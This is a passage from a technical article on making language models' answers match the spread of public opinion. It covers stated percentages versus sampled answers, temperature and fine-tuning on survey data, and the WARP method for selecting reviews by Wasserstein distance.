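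Well-known surveys are also less useful as tests. Wightman and colleagues note that models have probably seen both the questions and the published results of the World Values Survey in training. A model could match such a survey from memory and still do badly on a new question. Partly for this reason, they used the European Social Survey instead, but its latest answers date from 2023 and 2024, so models may have seen those too by the time they published in August 2026.

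## Answers a model gives and percentages it reports

A transport method needs a starting distribution and a target, and a language model has several distributions that could serve as the start. It may put nearly all its probability on "agree" and give that answer every time someone asks, yet report that only 55 percent of the public agrees. A developer who starts from the wrong distribution can match it to a poll without changing anything users see.

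### Three ways to read a model's distribution

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the three ways of getting a distribution from a model: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, counting many sampled answers, and asking the model to state percentages. To sample answers, they had the model write 30 in a row, as if 30 people were responding, instead of asking it the same question repeatedly.

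They first told models the chance that a biased coin would land heads, then asked for a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were often far from that chance. The percentages the models stated and the sequences of 30 flips they wrote came much closer.

Survey questions gave a similar result. The table shows the average total variation distance from people's answers to questions about American politics, international attitudes and interest in books.

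| | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The letter probabilities did worse than a baseline that gives every answer an equal share, which scored 0.363. Chance may explain part of the gap between the other two methods, because even 30 random draws from the real distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

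These models are old, but *Survey Response Generation* later compared eight methods on ten open models and also found that the percentages models reported consistently matched groups' distributions best.

Letter probabilities can also differ from what the same model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' most likely letters with their written answers to 414 opinion questions. The two differed 66 percent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13 percent for the largest. In some mismatches, the model wrote that it could not answer, even though one letter was more likely than the others. When the prompt included an example that ended in "C", the largest model's most likely letter was C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

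### How accurate stated percentages are

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) express the accuracy of such predictions as a number of survey respondents. A model is worth r respondents if its squared error, averaged over many questions, equals that of a random sample of r people. On 961 questions from older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate of sixteen models and was worth 23 respondents. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, a sample of 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points.

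On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the best model's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 49 respondents. These polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better than elsewhere. Having a model answer as sixteen separate personas did not consistently beat asking it for percentages directly.

Real survey results improved the percentages models state much more. When the researchers put a question's overall result in the prompt and asked for a breakdown by group, Claude Fable 5.2's percentages went from being worth a survey of 27 members of each group to being worth a survey of 163.

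### Base models and post-trained models

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to affect stated percentages and sampled answers in opposite ways. *Emulate or Estimate?* tests this on three base models and their post-trained counterparts, using 59 questions, each with four answers, from a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality. The researchers asked the models for the opinions of the whole American public and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and high earners.

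The sampled answers came from 100 free-text responses to each question, which the model gave without being shown the survey's options. Base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had, for example, just said "I am a Democrat." Post-trained models were instructed to reply as such a person. Another language model then sorted each response into one of the survey's four answers, and its choices matched a human annotator's on 74 percent of a test sample.

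The table gives the average W1 across the seven populations for one pair and for Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stated percentages. The largest possible W1 is 3.

| | Stated percentages | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, base | 0.460 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 32B, post-trained | 0.347 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | not tested |

Picking answers uniformly at random gave a W1 of 0.582. The post-trained Olmo model's W1 was well below that when it stated percentages but higher when it answered as a respondent, so its sampled answers matched the population less well than random ones.

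In all three pairs, the base model's sampled answers were closer to people's answers than the post-trained model's were, for every population and by both W1 and total variation. The post-trained models generally reported more accurate percentages, though the two models in the smallest pair were nearly equal, at 0.603 and 0.605.

The base models did better than uniform answers on W1 in 20 of 21 comparisons but on total variation in only 11, because their answers were often close to the right ones but not exactly right.

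Base models also understate differences between groups, while post-trained models exaggerate them. Among the six groups, the average total variation distance between two groups was about 70 percent of the human figure in base models and about twice the human figure in post-trained ones. Base models may shrink the differences even more than this, because chance variation between samples of 100 responses makes any two groups look further apart.

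A partial parity repair could therefore help a post-trained model, but it would make a base model's error worse.

The researchers could not check whether the same trade-off holds for the strongest models, because developers do not release the base versions.

### Why the same answer keeps coming back

Much of the problem with sampled answers is that post-trained models keep giving the same answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction without producing the requested mix.

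One obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that evens out a model's probabilities before it picks a token. If g is the natural logarithm of the odds between two answers at temperature 1, then at temperature T

odds = e^(g/T)

For some of the targets Jang and co-authors tested, g was above 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allowed, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17.

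Each stage of post-training moves a model's answers further from the requested mix. OLMo-2's average total variation distance from that mix was 0.24 in the base version, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training alone does not seem to be the cause, since a Qwen base model trained on trillions more tokens, but not on instructions, did no worse than the original.

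The same repetition appears on survey questions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer OpinionQA questions as various American personas. In 57 percent of the combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. Over 100 questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the public's answers, compared with 0.22 for the percentages the model reported. Matching the personas' demographics to those of the real respondents did not help. Varying the wording and the order of the options between personas reduced the distance to 0.36.

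Across questions, the error in the model's stated percentages had almost no correlation (0.008) with the error in its sampled answers. Testing a model's percentages therefore gives little indication of which questions it will answer badly in character.

Newer models still give too narrow a range of responses. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as economic games and personality questionnaires. General-purpose models predicted people's average behaviour better than models trained on behavioural data, but underestimated how much people differ.

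### Blending the two distributions

A model's stated percentages and letter probabilities can even have different top answers. Liu and colleagues asked three models to portray people from the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On average, the top answers differed on 37 percent of questions.

Stated percentages had better OpinionQA scores (0.84 to 0.88) than letter probabilities (0.77 to 0.80). But the two methods' most likely answers were about equally close to the population's most common answer. Stated percentages scored better because their spread across the options was more like that of people's answers, while letter probabilities were concentrated on one or two options.

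Liu and co-authors combine the two:

blend = w × letter probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

The weight w is between 0 and 1. In this invented example, figures are in percent:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| Stated percentages | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Blend with w = 0.2 | 37 | 41 | 22 |

B is now the most common answer, as in the letter probabilities, but A and C keep substantial shares.

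An algorithm sets w by minimizing the sum of two terms. One is the total variation distance between the blend and the stated percentages. The other is a penalty that applies when the blend's most common answer is not the one with the highest letter probability. The penalty equals a constant times the difference between the two answers' shares in the blend. A larger constant gives the letter probabilities more weight. Each model has one w per dataset, so the two answers still differ on some questions.

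Across six models and three datasets, the blend's most likely answer matched that of the letter probabilities on 95.6 percent of questions, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated percentages alone. But the average total variation distance from people's answers rose from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. Liu and colleagues chose the constant to maximize the match rate minus this distance, so a point of consistency counts as much as a point of accuracy. Someone who only wants to estimate public opinion has no reason to accept the extra error. Consistency matters more for judging the model itself, and the blend moved Mongolia from second place to tenth.

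The blend's advantage over letter probabilities shrank when measured with W1 instead of total variation, because the model's top answer is usually next to the population's on the answer scale.

The blend also matches only the model's most likely answer, not how often the model gives it. In the example, a model sampled at temperature 1 would answer B 85 percent of the time, but the blend reports 41 percent for B. So the blend still makes the model's answers look more varied than they are.

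### Repairs that do not reach the conversation

Repairing the percentages a model reports does not change its answers in conversation. Suppose a poll finds that 50 percent of people agree with a policy, 30 percent are neutral and 20 percent disagree. A model reports 40, 40 and 20 percent, but when users ask for its own opinion, its answers split 5, 90 and 5. The optimal transport plan from the reported percentages to the poll moves a quarter of the neutral mass to "agree". The repaired percentages match the poll, but a user who asks for the model's opinion still has a 90 percent chance of getting a neutral answer.

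Applying the same coupling to the conversational answers would not fix them either, because a coupling only works for the starting distribution it was calculated from. Moving a quarter of the neutral answers to "agree" gives 27.5, 67.5 and 5 percent, a distribution whose total variation distance from the poll is 0.375.

The developer could calculate a new coupling from the conversational answers, but 90 percent of them are tied, so most of the changes would be random. The developer could instead pass the stated percentages to a separate random sampler, an option Meister and colleagues mention. The sampler would draw "disagree" 20 percent of the time, and the developer could then instruct the model to answer from whichever position was drawn. This suits a simulated survey, where the questions and options are known in advance. A chatbot would also have to recognize when a user's question calls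 for a draw, and keep to the same position for the rest of the conversation.

Changing the probabilities inside the model takes separate training. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a small post-trained Qwen model to draw answers in the proportions a prompt specifies. For each prompt, the model produces 64 answers, and each answer earns the reward

2 × (its target share − its share among the other 63 answers)

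If the target for "agree" is 30 percent and half of the other answers are "agree", another "agree" gets a reward of −0.4. Answers that appear less often than their targets get positive rewards, so the model learns to give them more often. Giving all 64 answers one shared score would not work, because in this kind of training the model learns only from differences between rewards within a group.

On new prompts about coloured balls in an urn and about national opinion, the training removed 80 to 92 percent of the error beyond what chance would produce. It removed 61 to 72 percent on book preferences, which the model had not trained on. When the urn and opinion prompts left out the percentages, so that the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country, the training removed 56 to 69 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 points.

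*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports similar gains from fine-tuning 12 models. The improvement carried over only partly to ordinary language tasks, and arithmetic reasoning got worse, so a developer who makes a model's answers more varied also needs to check what else has changed.

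## Fine-tuning on survey answers: three experiments

Even if a model can follow proportions given in a prompt, someone has to supply them. Fine-tuning the model on survey results, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, might instead teach it to predict opinions on questions nobody has polled. Three experiments have tried this and measured the results in W1, but they trained their models on different targets.

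Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on the distribution of answers within each of 22 American groups. Jo trained a much smaller model on the answers of the American public as a whole. Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five groups that a model portrayed worst and trained it on only the most common answer in each.

| Trained on | 22 groups | Whole public | Five worst-matched groups |
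|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to learn | Share of every answer | Share of every answer | Commonest answer only |
| Test questions | About 630, from two pollsters | About 230, from Pew | One, on religion |
| Where researchers looked for further effects | Groups left out of training | General knowledge, stories, jokes | 58 other groups in three countries |

### Training on every answer's share

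Suh and co-authors built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions. They used 3,229 of these, from Pew polls that OpinionQA leaves out, for training. The other 133 come from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey by a different organisation, and were used only for testing. For each question, SubPOP gives the share of people who chose each answer in each of 22 groups, such as Republicans, college graduates, Southerners and Muslims.

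Each training example works in three steps:

1. The prompt names a group by showing a background question with its answer, such as which region the respondent lives in. The survey question follows, with lettered options.
2. The model assigns a probability to each letter.
3. The training adjusts the model to reduce the KL divergence between the group's real shares and those probabilities.

The researchers chose KL divergence because it heavily penalizes a model that gives little probability to an answer many people chose. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common method that takes little computing power. LoRA keeps the model's original parameters (the numbers learned in earlier training) fixed and trains a small set of extra ones.

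The table shows the average W1 over all questions and groups for the smallest and largest models. These averages are small enough to imply that the distances are normalized, since uniform answers to the education question alone are 0.88 steps from the public's.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, before training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
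| Llama-2-7B, after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, before training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| People, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |

For the last row, Suh and colleagues drew new samples at random from each group's actual respondents and measured how far these were from the original results. That distance is about the best any model could do. Llama-2-7B started out hardly better than uniform guessing, and training closed 47 percent of the gap between its starting error and that of the resampled respondents. Putting five similar questions with their real results in the prompt, instead of training, didn't help (0.186).

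The second column matters because a model trained on Pew polls might have learned only patterns specific to Pew's questionnaires. The General Social Survey has different respondents and different wording, yet Llama-2-7B's error fell by about the same proportion. Both surveys are American, however. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models in a similar way on whole countries' answers. Their method beat the alternatives even on a survey not used in training, but they report that even their best models struggled, especially with new questions.

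All 22 groups benefited. For Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning closed 38 to 54 percent of the gap, a range that Suh and colleagues attribute to giving every group the same number of training examples. Groups absent from training gained almost as much, averaging 43 percent. For example, the distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096, although SubPOP's training data doesn't divide people by age. Among these groups, people in the "other" race category and Orthodox Christians gained the least, at under 30 percent.

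A model's answers could get closer to every group's just by getting closer to those of Americans in general. To rule this out, the researchers compared each group's real answers with those the model gave when the prompt named a different group. Among people, disagreement grows with the difference in education. Llama-2-7B didn't show this pattern before training but did afterwards, even though the training data included only two of the six education levels.

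More data would help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from the full dataset. Extrapolating from the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data, or around 80,000 questions, would bring Mistral-7B from 0.096 to 0.07. Pew runs about 20 polls a year and SubPOP took about 60 questions from each, so Pew alone would need more than 60 years to supply that many.

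### A transport loss made little difference

Suh and colleagues trained their models on KL divergence and used W1 to evaluate them. They also tried W1 as the loss (the quantity that training reduces), fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 90 percent of OpinionQA and holding back the rest. The model trained on W1 and the one trained on KL divergence reached about the same W1 on the held-back questions, but the model trained on W1 had a higher KL divergence. The researchers kept KL divergence because it also works when answers have no order.

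There is a mathematical reason for this result. Mass can't travel further than the length of the scale, so the normalized W1 is never more than the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits total variation in turn:

W1 / (N − 1) ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

For the model that picks an answer to the education question at random, the three quantities are 0.29, 0.38 and 0.42. Training that brings KL divergence to zero must therefore also bring W1 to zero. But a low W1 does not guarantee a low KL divergence, because dropping a rare answer may raise KL while hardly affecting W1. This fits the higher KL that Suh and colleagues saw after training on W1.

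A small KL divergence also means that the model's answers are about as varied as people's. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. On the education question, that chance is 41 percent for two Americans and 100 percent for a model that always gives the same answer. They prove that the model's chance differs from people's by at most √KL.

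They then fine-tuned four small models on individual respondents' answers to three large surveys. Before training, three of the models typically had a chance of repetition 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Smaller training sets could widen the gap. On the General Social Survey, one model that began close to the human level rose to 2.2 times it before it fell back.

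For survey questions with a few ordered answers, optimal transport is useful for measuring the error but doesn't seem necessary for reducing it. This conclusion comes from a single trial with one model. The trial was not designed to test cases where the model can't get close to the target and a near miss is much better than a distant one, and a W1 loss might still have an advantage there.

The content of the training examples mattered much more than the choice of loss. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on each group's most common answer, its W1 on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 before training. Training on 100 copies of each question, with the answers divided in proportion to their shares, worked nearly as well as using the shares directly (0.107 against 0.106). Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on different communities' texts, has the same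 weakness as training on the most common answers. In the researchers' test, it picked a group's most common answer more often than an untrained model did, but its W1 was 0.285, far worse than uniform guessing.

### Using transport to build the target

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, ask why a developer who already has survey data on a question should fine-tune a model instead of using the data directly. They sampled between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents from each of five large surveys, fine-tuned models on the sample, and used them to predict the full survey's results for each small group of similar people. The sample's own results had an average W1 of 0.135 from the full survey's. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the method of Suh and colleagues, reduced this only to 0.121 with Qwen3-4B and raised it slightly, to 0.139,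 with Llama3-8B.

To fix this, the researchers add a second round of training that uses a transport map. They take two groups that differ in one trait, such as rural and urban people who are otherwise alike, and match their answers by rank, as in the fair regression theorem. The differences between the matched answers show how opinions shift from one group to the other. The researchers pool these shifts over all pairs of groups with the same difference, apply the pooled shift to the model's answers for one group, and use the shifted answers as the training target for the smaller group. The loss is still KL divergence.

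This lowered W1 to 0.106 with Qwen3-4B and 0.113 with Llama3-8B, because information from larger groups improved the estimates for groups with few respondents. Qwen3-4B improved on the raw sample for only 48 to 63 percent of groups with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the survey, but for at least 94 percent with the second round. The gain mostly disappears when the sample is large. The method's theory also assumes that background traits are independent, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue.

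Fair regression uses the same rank-by-rank lookup to remove the difference between two groups. Here the lookup preserves that difference, so it can be used for a model meant to report what each group thinks.

### What a temperature setting can fix

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer may not need fine-tuning, because raising its temperature might improve it enough. Jo compared the two approaches on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a post-trained model with one billion parameters, using a version of OpinionQA with 1,506 questions. Jo trained on 70 percent of the questions, used 15 percent to choose the best version of the model, and tested on the remaining 15 percent. The loss was cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by an amount the model can't affect, so Jo's training was the same kind that Suh and colleagues used, but without groups.

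| | Mean W1 |
|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, on the training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, on the test questions | 0.13 |

The third row is a benchmark, because choosing the best temperature for a question requires already knowing how people answered it. The fine-tuned model came close to that benchmark on questions whose results were not in its training data.

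Even the best temperature leaves some error because adjusting it cannot change which of two answers is more likely. Temperature only divides the logarithm of the odds between them, so odds above 1 stay above 1.

Suppose the public splits 10, 30 and 60 percent over three ordered answers, and a model gives them 60, 30 and 10 percent. W1 is 1.0 step. Raising the temperature moves the model's three probabilities toward equality, which lowers W1 toward 0.5, and no temperature can bring it below that. Fine-tuning can lower it further because it can make the third answer the most likely.

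Fine-tuning reduced the untouched model's error by 0.09, and a single temperature alone reduces it by 0.05. More than half of the improvement might therefore come from the model becoming less certain, which requires no knowledge of anybody's opinions. Jo doesn't report a score for uniform answers. In the SubPOP experiment, uniform answers scored 0.178 on a different selection of OpinionQA questions, so a model that scores 0.17 may be doing little better than guessing.

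This complicates Jo's test of whether training on one topic carries over to others. Jo collected further Pew data on eight topics, including religion, gender, politics and Covid-19, trained a model on each, and tested it on the others. W1 fell in nearly every combination. The largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions, after training on politics or Covid-19, and on questions about the culture around technology, after training on technology.

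Jo attributes this to opinions on these topics being related. That is plausible for the largest gains, but a model that had only learned to spread its probability more evenly across the answers would also improve on almost every topic. Comparing each result with the original model at its best single temperature would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Lost knowledge and unfinished jokes

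Jo also tested for other effects of the training. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the model trained on opinions got fewer answers right in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo shows, and was less certain of its answers. This may be because both tasks use lettered options, and the model had learned to divide its probability among A, B, C and D even when a question has only one correct answer. The model's ordinary conversation did not noticeably change.

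Training on *Family Feud*, the game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said, showed the opposite pattern. These answers aren't labeled with letters and may be several tokens long, so Jo matched the shares one token at a time. If "umbrella" is split into "um" and "brella", the training first teaches the model how often people's answers begin with "um", then how often "brella" comes next. The first token gets extra weight because all the later tokens depend on it.

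The match improved only modestly. On test questions, the average total variation distance between the model's answers and people's fell from about 0.74 to 0.67. On about 30 percent of questions before training, and 20 percent after, the model gave none of the answers people gave. The model's general knowledge also improved, perhaps because the game show's questions are about everyday facts.

However, the model could no longer tell a complete joke. It would write something like "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" and stop without a punchline. It also cut off about a third of its short stories early, and more of its stories than before were about a girl in a village. The training answers were only a few words long, so the model learned to end its replies early, which explains most of this more simply than the loss of creative ability Jo describes. The jokes did become more varied, as the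 original model had mostly told one kind.

Jo's evidence here is limited to 100 replies to each of eight prompts, from one very small model, but it shows that a developer can't judge this kind of training by W1 alone. W1 measures how well the model's answers match people's, so it wouldn't reflect the lost punchlines or the lower MMLU scores.

### Training on the worst-matched groups

Suh and colleagues trained on all their groups at once. Czolgowski and Iyasele started with the groups a model portrays worst, as a developer with less time might do. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey by country, sex, age and education into 17 American, 23 Slovak and 23 Chinese profiles, 63 in all. Slovakia stood in for Poland, where the survey had no recent data. They then asked models to answer as each profile how important God is in their life, on a scale from 1 to 10.

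The five worst-matched profiles were all American for the Polish model Bielik-11B and all Chinese for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. The researchers ranked profiles by the lower end of each distance's confidence interval to avoid selecting a small, noisy group by chance. They then fine-tuned each model on its five profiles' answers to other questions, about 200 per profile, excluding any about religion. This produced 1,180 training examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and training took less than 15 minutes per model.

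The table shows the average percentage change in W1 on the question about God. Negative numbers are improvements.

| | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The five trained profiles | −16.8 (all 5 improved) | +13.9 (4 of 5 worsened by at least 13 percent) |
| Other American profiles | +6.3 (6 of 12 worsened) | −13.5 (1 of 17 worsened) |
| Slovak profiles | −10.4 (3 of 23 worsened) | +1.6 (10 of 23 worsened) |
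| Other Chinese profiles | +50.2 (20 of 23 worsened) | +27.6 (16 of 18 worsened) |

Bielik's five American profiles improved, but its portrayals of Chinese people got much worse. The distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education more than tripled, to 0.439, which was higher than for any profile before training. After training, the five worst-matched profiles were all Chinese, and four of them were over 65.

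Most of this was not visible in the average. Over the 58 profiles that were not in Bielik's training, average normalized W1 rose by 0.019, too small a change to distinguish from chance. A developer who checked only that figure would have concluded that the training was safe.

In the published figures, training increased the average distance over all 63 profiles. The distance fell by 0.058 for each of the five trained profiles, or 0.29 in total, but rose by about 1.1 in total for the other 58. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe this as bias moving from one cultural group to another, which understates the overall loss. Training was also meant to help the worst-matched profiles, but the average distance for the worst five rose from 0.34 to 0.38.

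Bielik's accuracy became more equal across the three countries. Its average distance was 0.17 for China, 0.25 for Slovakia and 0.29 for the United States before training, and about 0.25, 0.22 and 0.28 afterwards. Much of this is levelling down, because accuracy fell for China, where it had been highest.

The researchers think this happened because training pushed Bielik's answers towards the religious end of the scale for everyone. This helped with Americans and Slovaks, whose answers average 6.7 and 6.4, but not with Chinese respondents, whose answers average 2.8, with over half answering 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele take the improvement on an unseen question as evidence that the model learned something about American culture. But learning how Americans in particular answer need not have changed its answers for Chinese people.

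Qwen's failure is harder to explain. Its answers for Chinese men over 65 with a medium level of education were already much too religious, and training made them more so. The researchers suggest that Qwen may be too small or that its earlier post-training made its answers harder to change, but they can't separate these causes from its smaller training set and larger initial error.

### Commonest answers and full shares

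Czolgowski and Iyasele trained their models on the most common answer to each question, so neither model learned from it how a group's opinions are distributed. On the education question, a model that learned its training target perfectly would always answer "a top priority" when portraying the American public, even though nearly half the public answered differently. When Suh and colleagues tried the same kind of target, the improvement was less than a sixth of what they got by training on the share of people who gave each answer.

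The harm to Chinese profiles is therefore weak evidence against matching distributions, because it may have come from training on the most common answers, from training on only five profiles, or from both. It is better evidence for checking for harm in each population separately, since a small average change can hide large losses for one population.

Suh and colleagues avoided both problems by training on full answer shares for 22 groups at once, and the match improved for every group. But all their groups were American, so their results can't show whether improving the match for Americans worsens it for people elsewhere. Jo's model had no groups to trade off against each other. A direct test would be to train a model on one country's full answer shares and then measure the error for every other country. The test could include a safeguard that Czolgowski and Iyasele propose, a training penalty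 that applies whenever W1 rises for groups outside the training data.

A model can get closer to every group without learning how the groups differ. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) scores this separately. For each question, it calculates the normalized W1 between every pair of groups, once from the survey and once from the model's answers. One score compares the typical size of the distances in the two sets. Another, called structure, is the rank correlation between the two sets, so it is high when groups that are similar in the survey are also similar in the model's answers.

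They tested models on four questions from the World Values Survey and found that matching each group fairly well took almost no knowledge of the groups. Median accuracy (1 minus the average distance) was 0.83, but the median structure score was only 0.06. Giving every group the survey's overall average was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 tests. Suh and colleagues did not include this baseline, although their test with mismatched groups addresses the same concern.

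Da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned six models towards German or Mexican opinions, using a single target answer per question. Training on Mexican answers moved the models' average 0.038 closer to the Mexican average. It did not improve the structure score, and the sizes of the models' differences between Mexican groups became less realistic.

On one small model, the researchers also tried training on group shares, as Suh and colleagues had done, but the structure score was still the weakest part of the result. The comparison was not controlled, because the training data and target populations also differed, but it suggests a limit to what a model can learn from SubPOP. Each SubPOP group has a single trait, such as "Republican" or "Hispanic", while da Silva and colleagues tested combinations of traits, such as married, employed women of a certain age and education in a particular country.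 A model can learn the opinions of women and of married people without learning those of married women.

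## WARP: selecting documents to match the spread of reviews

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and control which documents it receives. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and base their answers on the results, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If someone asks what guests think of hotel breakfasts, the search usually returns the reviews most similar to the question. If these are more positive than breakfast reviews in general, the summary will be too positive, even if every sentence in it comes from a real guest.

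*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose the reviews so that their opinions match a target distribution. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), from the same team at Amazon, give the reasoning in an earlier paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. More evidence should bring a system closer to a single answer when the question is factual, such as what the corporate tax rate is, but closer to the distribution of people's views when the question is what small business owners think of the tax. Of the 36 benchmarks they surveyed, only one tested how well a system summarizes opinions.

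### From reviews to an answer

WARP works in five steps:

1. **Label the reviews.** A language model reads each review once and lists the topics it discusses. For each topic, it records whether the opinion is positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and how strong it is. This gives a score of −30, −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 or 30, with neutral and mixed opinions at 0.
2. **Compute the target.** This is the share of reviews on the topic that have each score.
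3. **Search.** The system finds the 200 documents most similar to the question.
4. **Fill the gaps.** If a view is much rarer in these results than in the target, the system searches again with a question aimed at that view, such as "What are the biggest complaints about the pool?" A simpler version looks further down the original results for reviews on the topic, taking the strongest opinions first.
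5. **Select.** The system discards reviews that don't discuss the topic. It then adds one review at a time, always choosing the one that makes the W1 distance between the selection and the target smallest. If several are equally good, it takes the one most similar to the question.

A language model then summarizes the selected reviews, with an instruction to represent opinions proportionally. The selection step needs no training and nearly always takes less than a third of a second.

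### A selection by hand

Suppose 60 percent of reviews of hotel pools score 20 and 40 percent score −20, and the system has to choose five reviews. If it starts with a review that scores 20, the 40 percent of the target at −20 is 40 points away, so W1 is 0.4 × 40 = 16. Starting with −20 would give 0.6 × 40 = 24, so the system first picks a review that scores 20. The table shows the whole selection.

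| Review added | Share of selection at 20 | W1 from the target |
|---|---|---|
| First: 20 | 100 percent | 16 |
| Second: −20 | 50 percent | 4 |
| Third: 20 | 67 percent | 2.7 |
| Fourth: −20 | 50 percent | 4 |
| Fifth: 20 | 60 percent | 0 |

The fourth review increases the distance because four reviews can't split 60 to 40, but another 20 would have increased it to 6.

The order of the scores matters when the search finds no review with the exact score needed. Suppose the only negative reviews it finds score −30. W1 treats −30 as close to −20, so the system still chooses three positive reviews and two negative ones, at a distance of 4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores order and treats −30 as a complete mismatch, so a system that minimized it would choose five positive reviews and leave out the negative ones.

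A small selection can also leave out a small minority under W1. If 8 percent of reviews score −20 and the rest score 20, five positive reviews are closer to the target than four positive and one negative, because one negative review in five would put the minority at 20 percent. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a system that avoids this with a fixed quota of two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, as long as the search finds enough of each, but the quota gives an 8 percent minority as much space as the majority.

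### How much closer the selections came

Thakur and colleagues tested WARP on about 8,000 documents from Amazon's seller forums, 14,000 Yelp reviews of hotels and 13,000 reviews of cars. They chose 26 topics on which opinions were divided, such as breakfast or resale value, and asked six questions about each, 156 in all. The table shows the average W1 for selections of 20 documents. One step on the sentiment scale is 10 points, and the largest possible distance is 60.

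| How the system chose documents | Seller forums | Hotels | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the question | 10.33 | 13.60 | 13.33 |
| Topic filter, then lowest Jensen–Shannon | 8.87 | 3.00 | 4.54 |
| Topic filter, then lowest W1 | 8.84 | 2.76 | 4.14 |
| The same, after looking further down the results | 8.59 | 1.52 | 4.14 |
| Blend of similarity and W1, no topic filter | 5.86 | 4.02 | 3.41 |

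On hotels, W1 fell from 13.60 to 2.76, or from about 1.4 steps to 0.3. The topic filter accounts for about 57 percent of the improvement. Only 40 percent of the reviews most similar to the question discussed the topic at all, and keeping only reviews that did, while still choosing the most similar ones, reduced W1 to 7.38. Matching the target shares with the order-blind measure reduced it to 3.00, about 40 percent of the improvement. Using W1 instead, which takes the order of the scores into account, reduced it to 2.76, only about 2 percent of the improvement. One likely reason order added so little is that the search usually finds reviews with the right scores, so the system seldom has to choose between scores that are slightly off and scores that are far off.

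The method in the last row is meant for collections with few documents on the topic. It has the lowest W1 in the table for seller forums and cars, but the low W1 for cars means little because only 22 percent of the car reviews it chose discussed the topic, compared with 86 percent when the system used the filter. W1 depends only on the sentiment scores, so praise for a car's fuel economy can count the same as praise for its resale value.

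The choice of questions also affects the results. For each topic, one of the six questions asks only for complaints and another only for praise, but all six have the same target. A search that correctly returns only complaints when a user asks for them therefore gets a poor W1. Some of the measured improvement may come from questions that shouldn't have a balanced answer. As with Gemini's images of people, a developer has to decide which requests the target should apply to.

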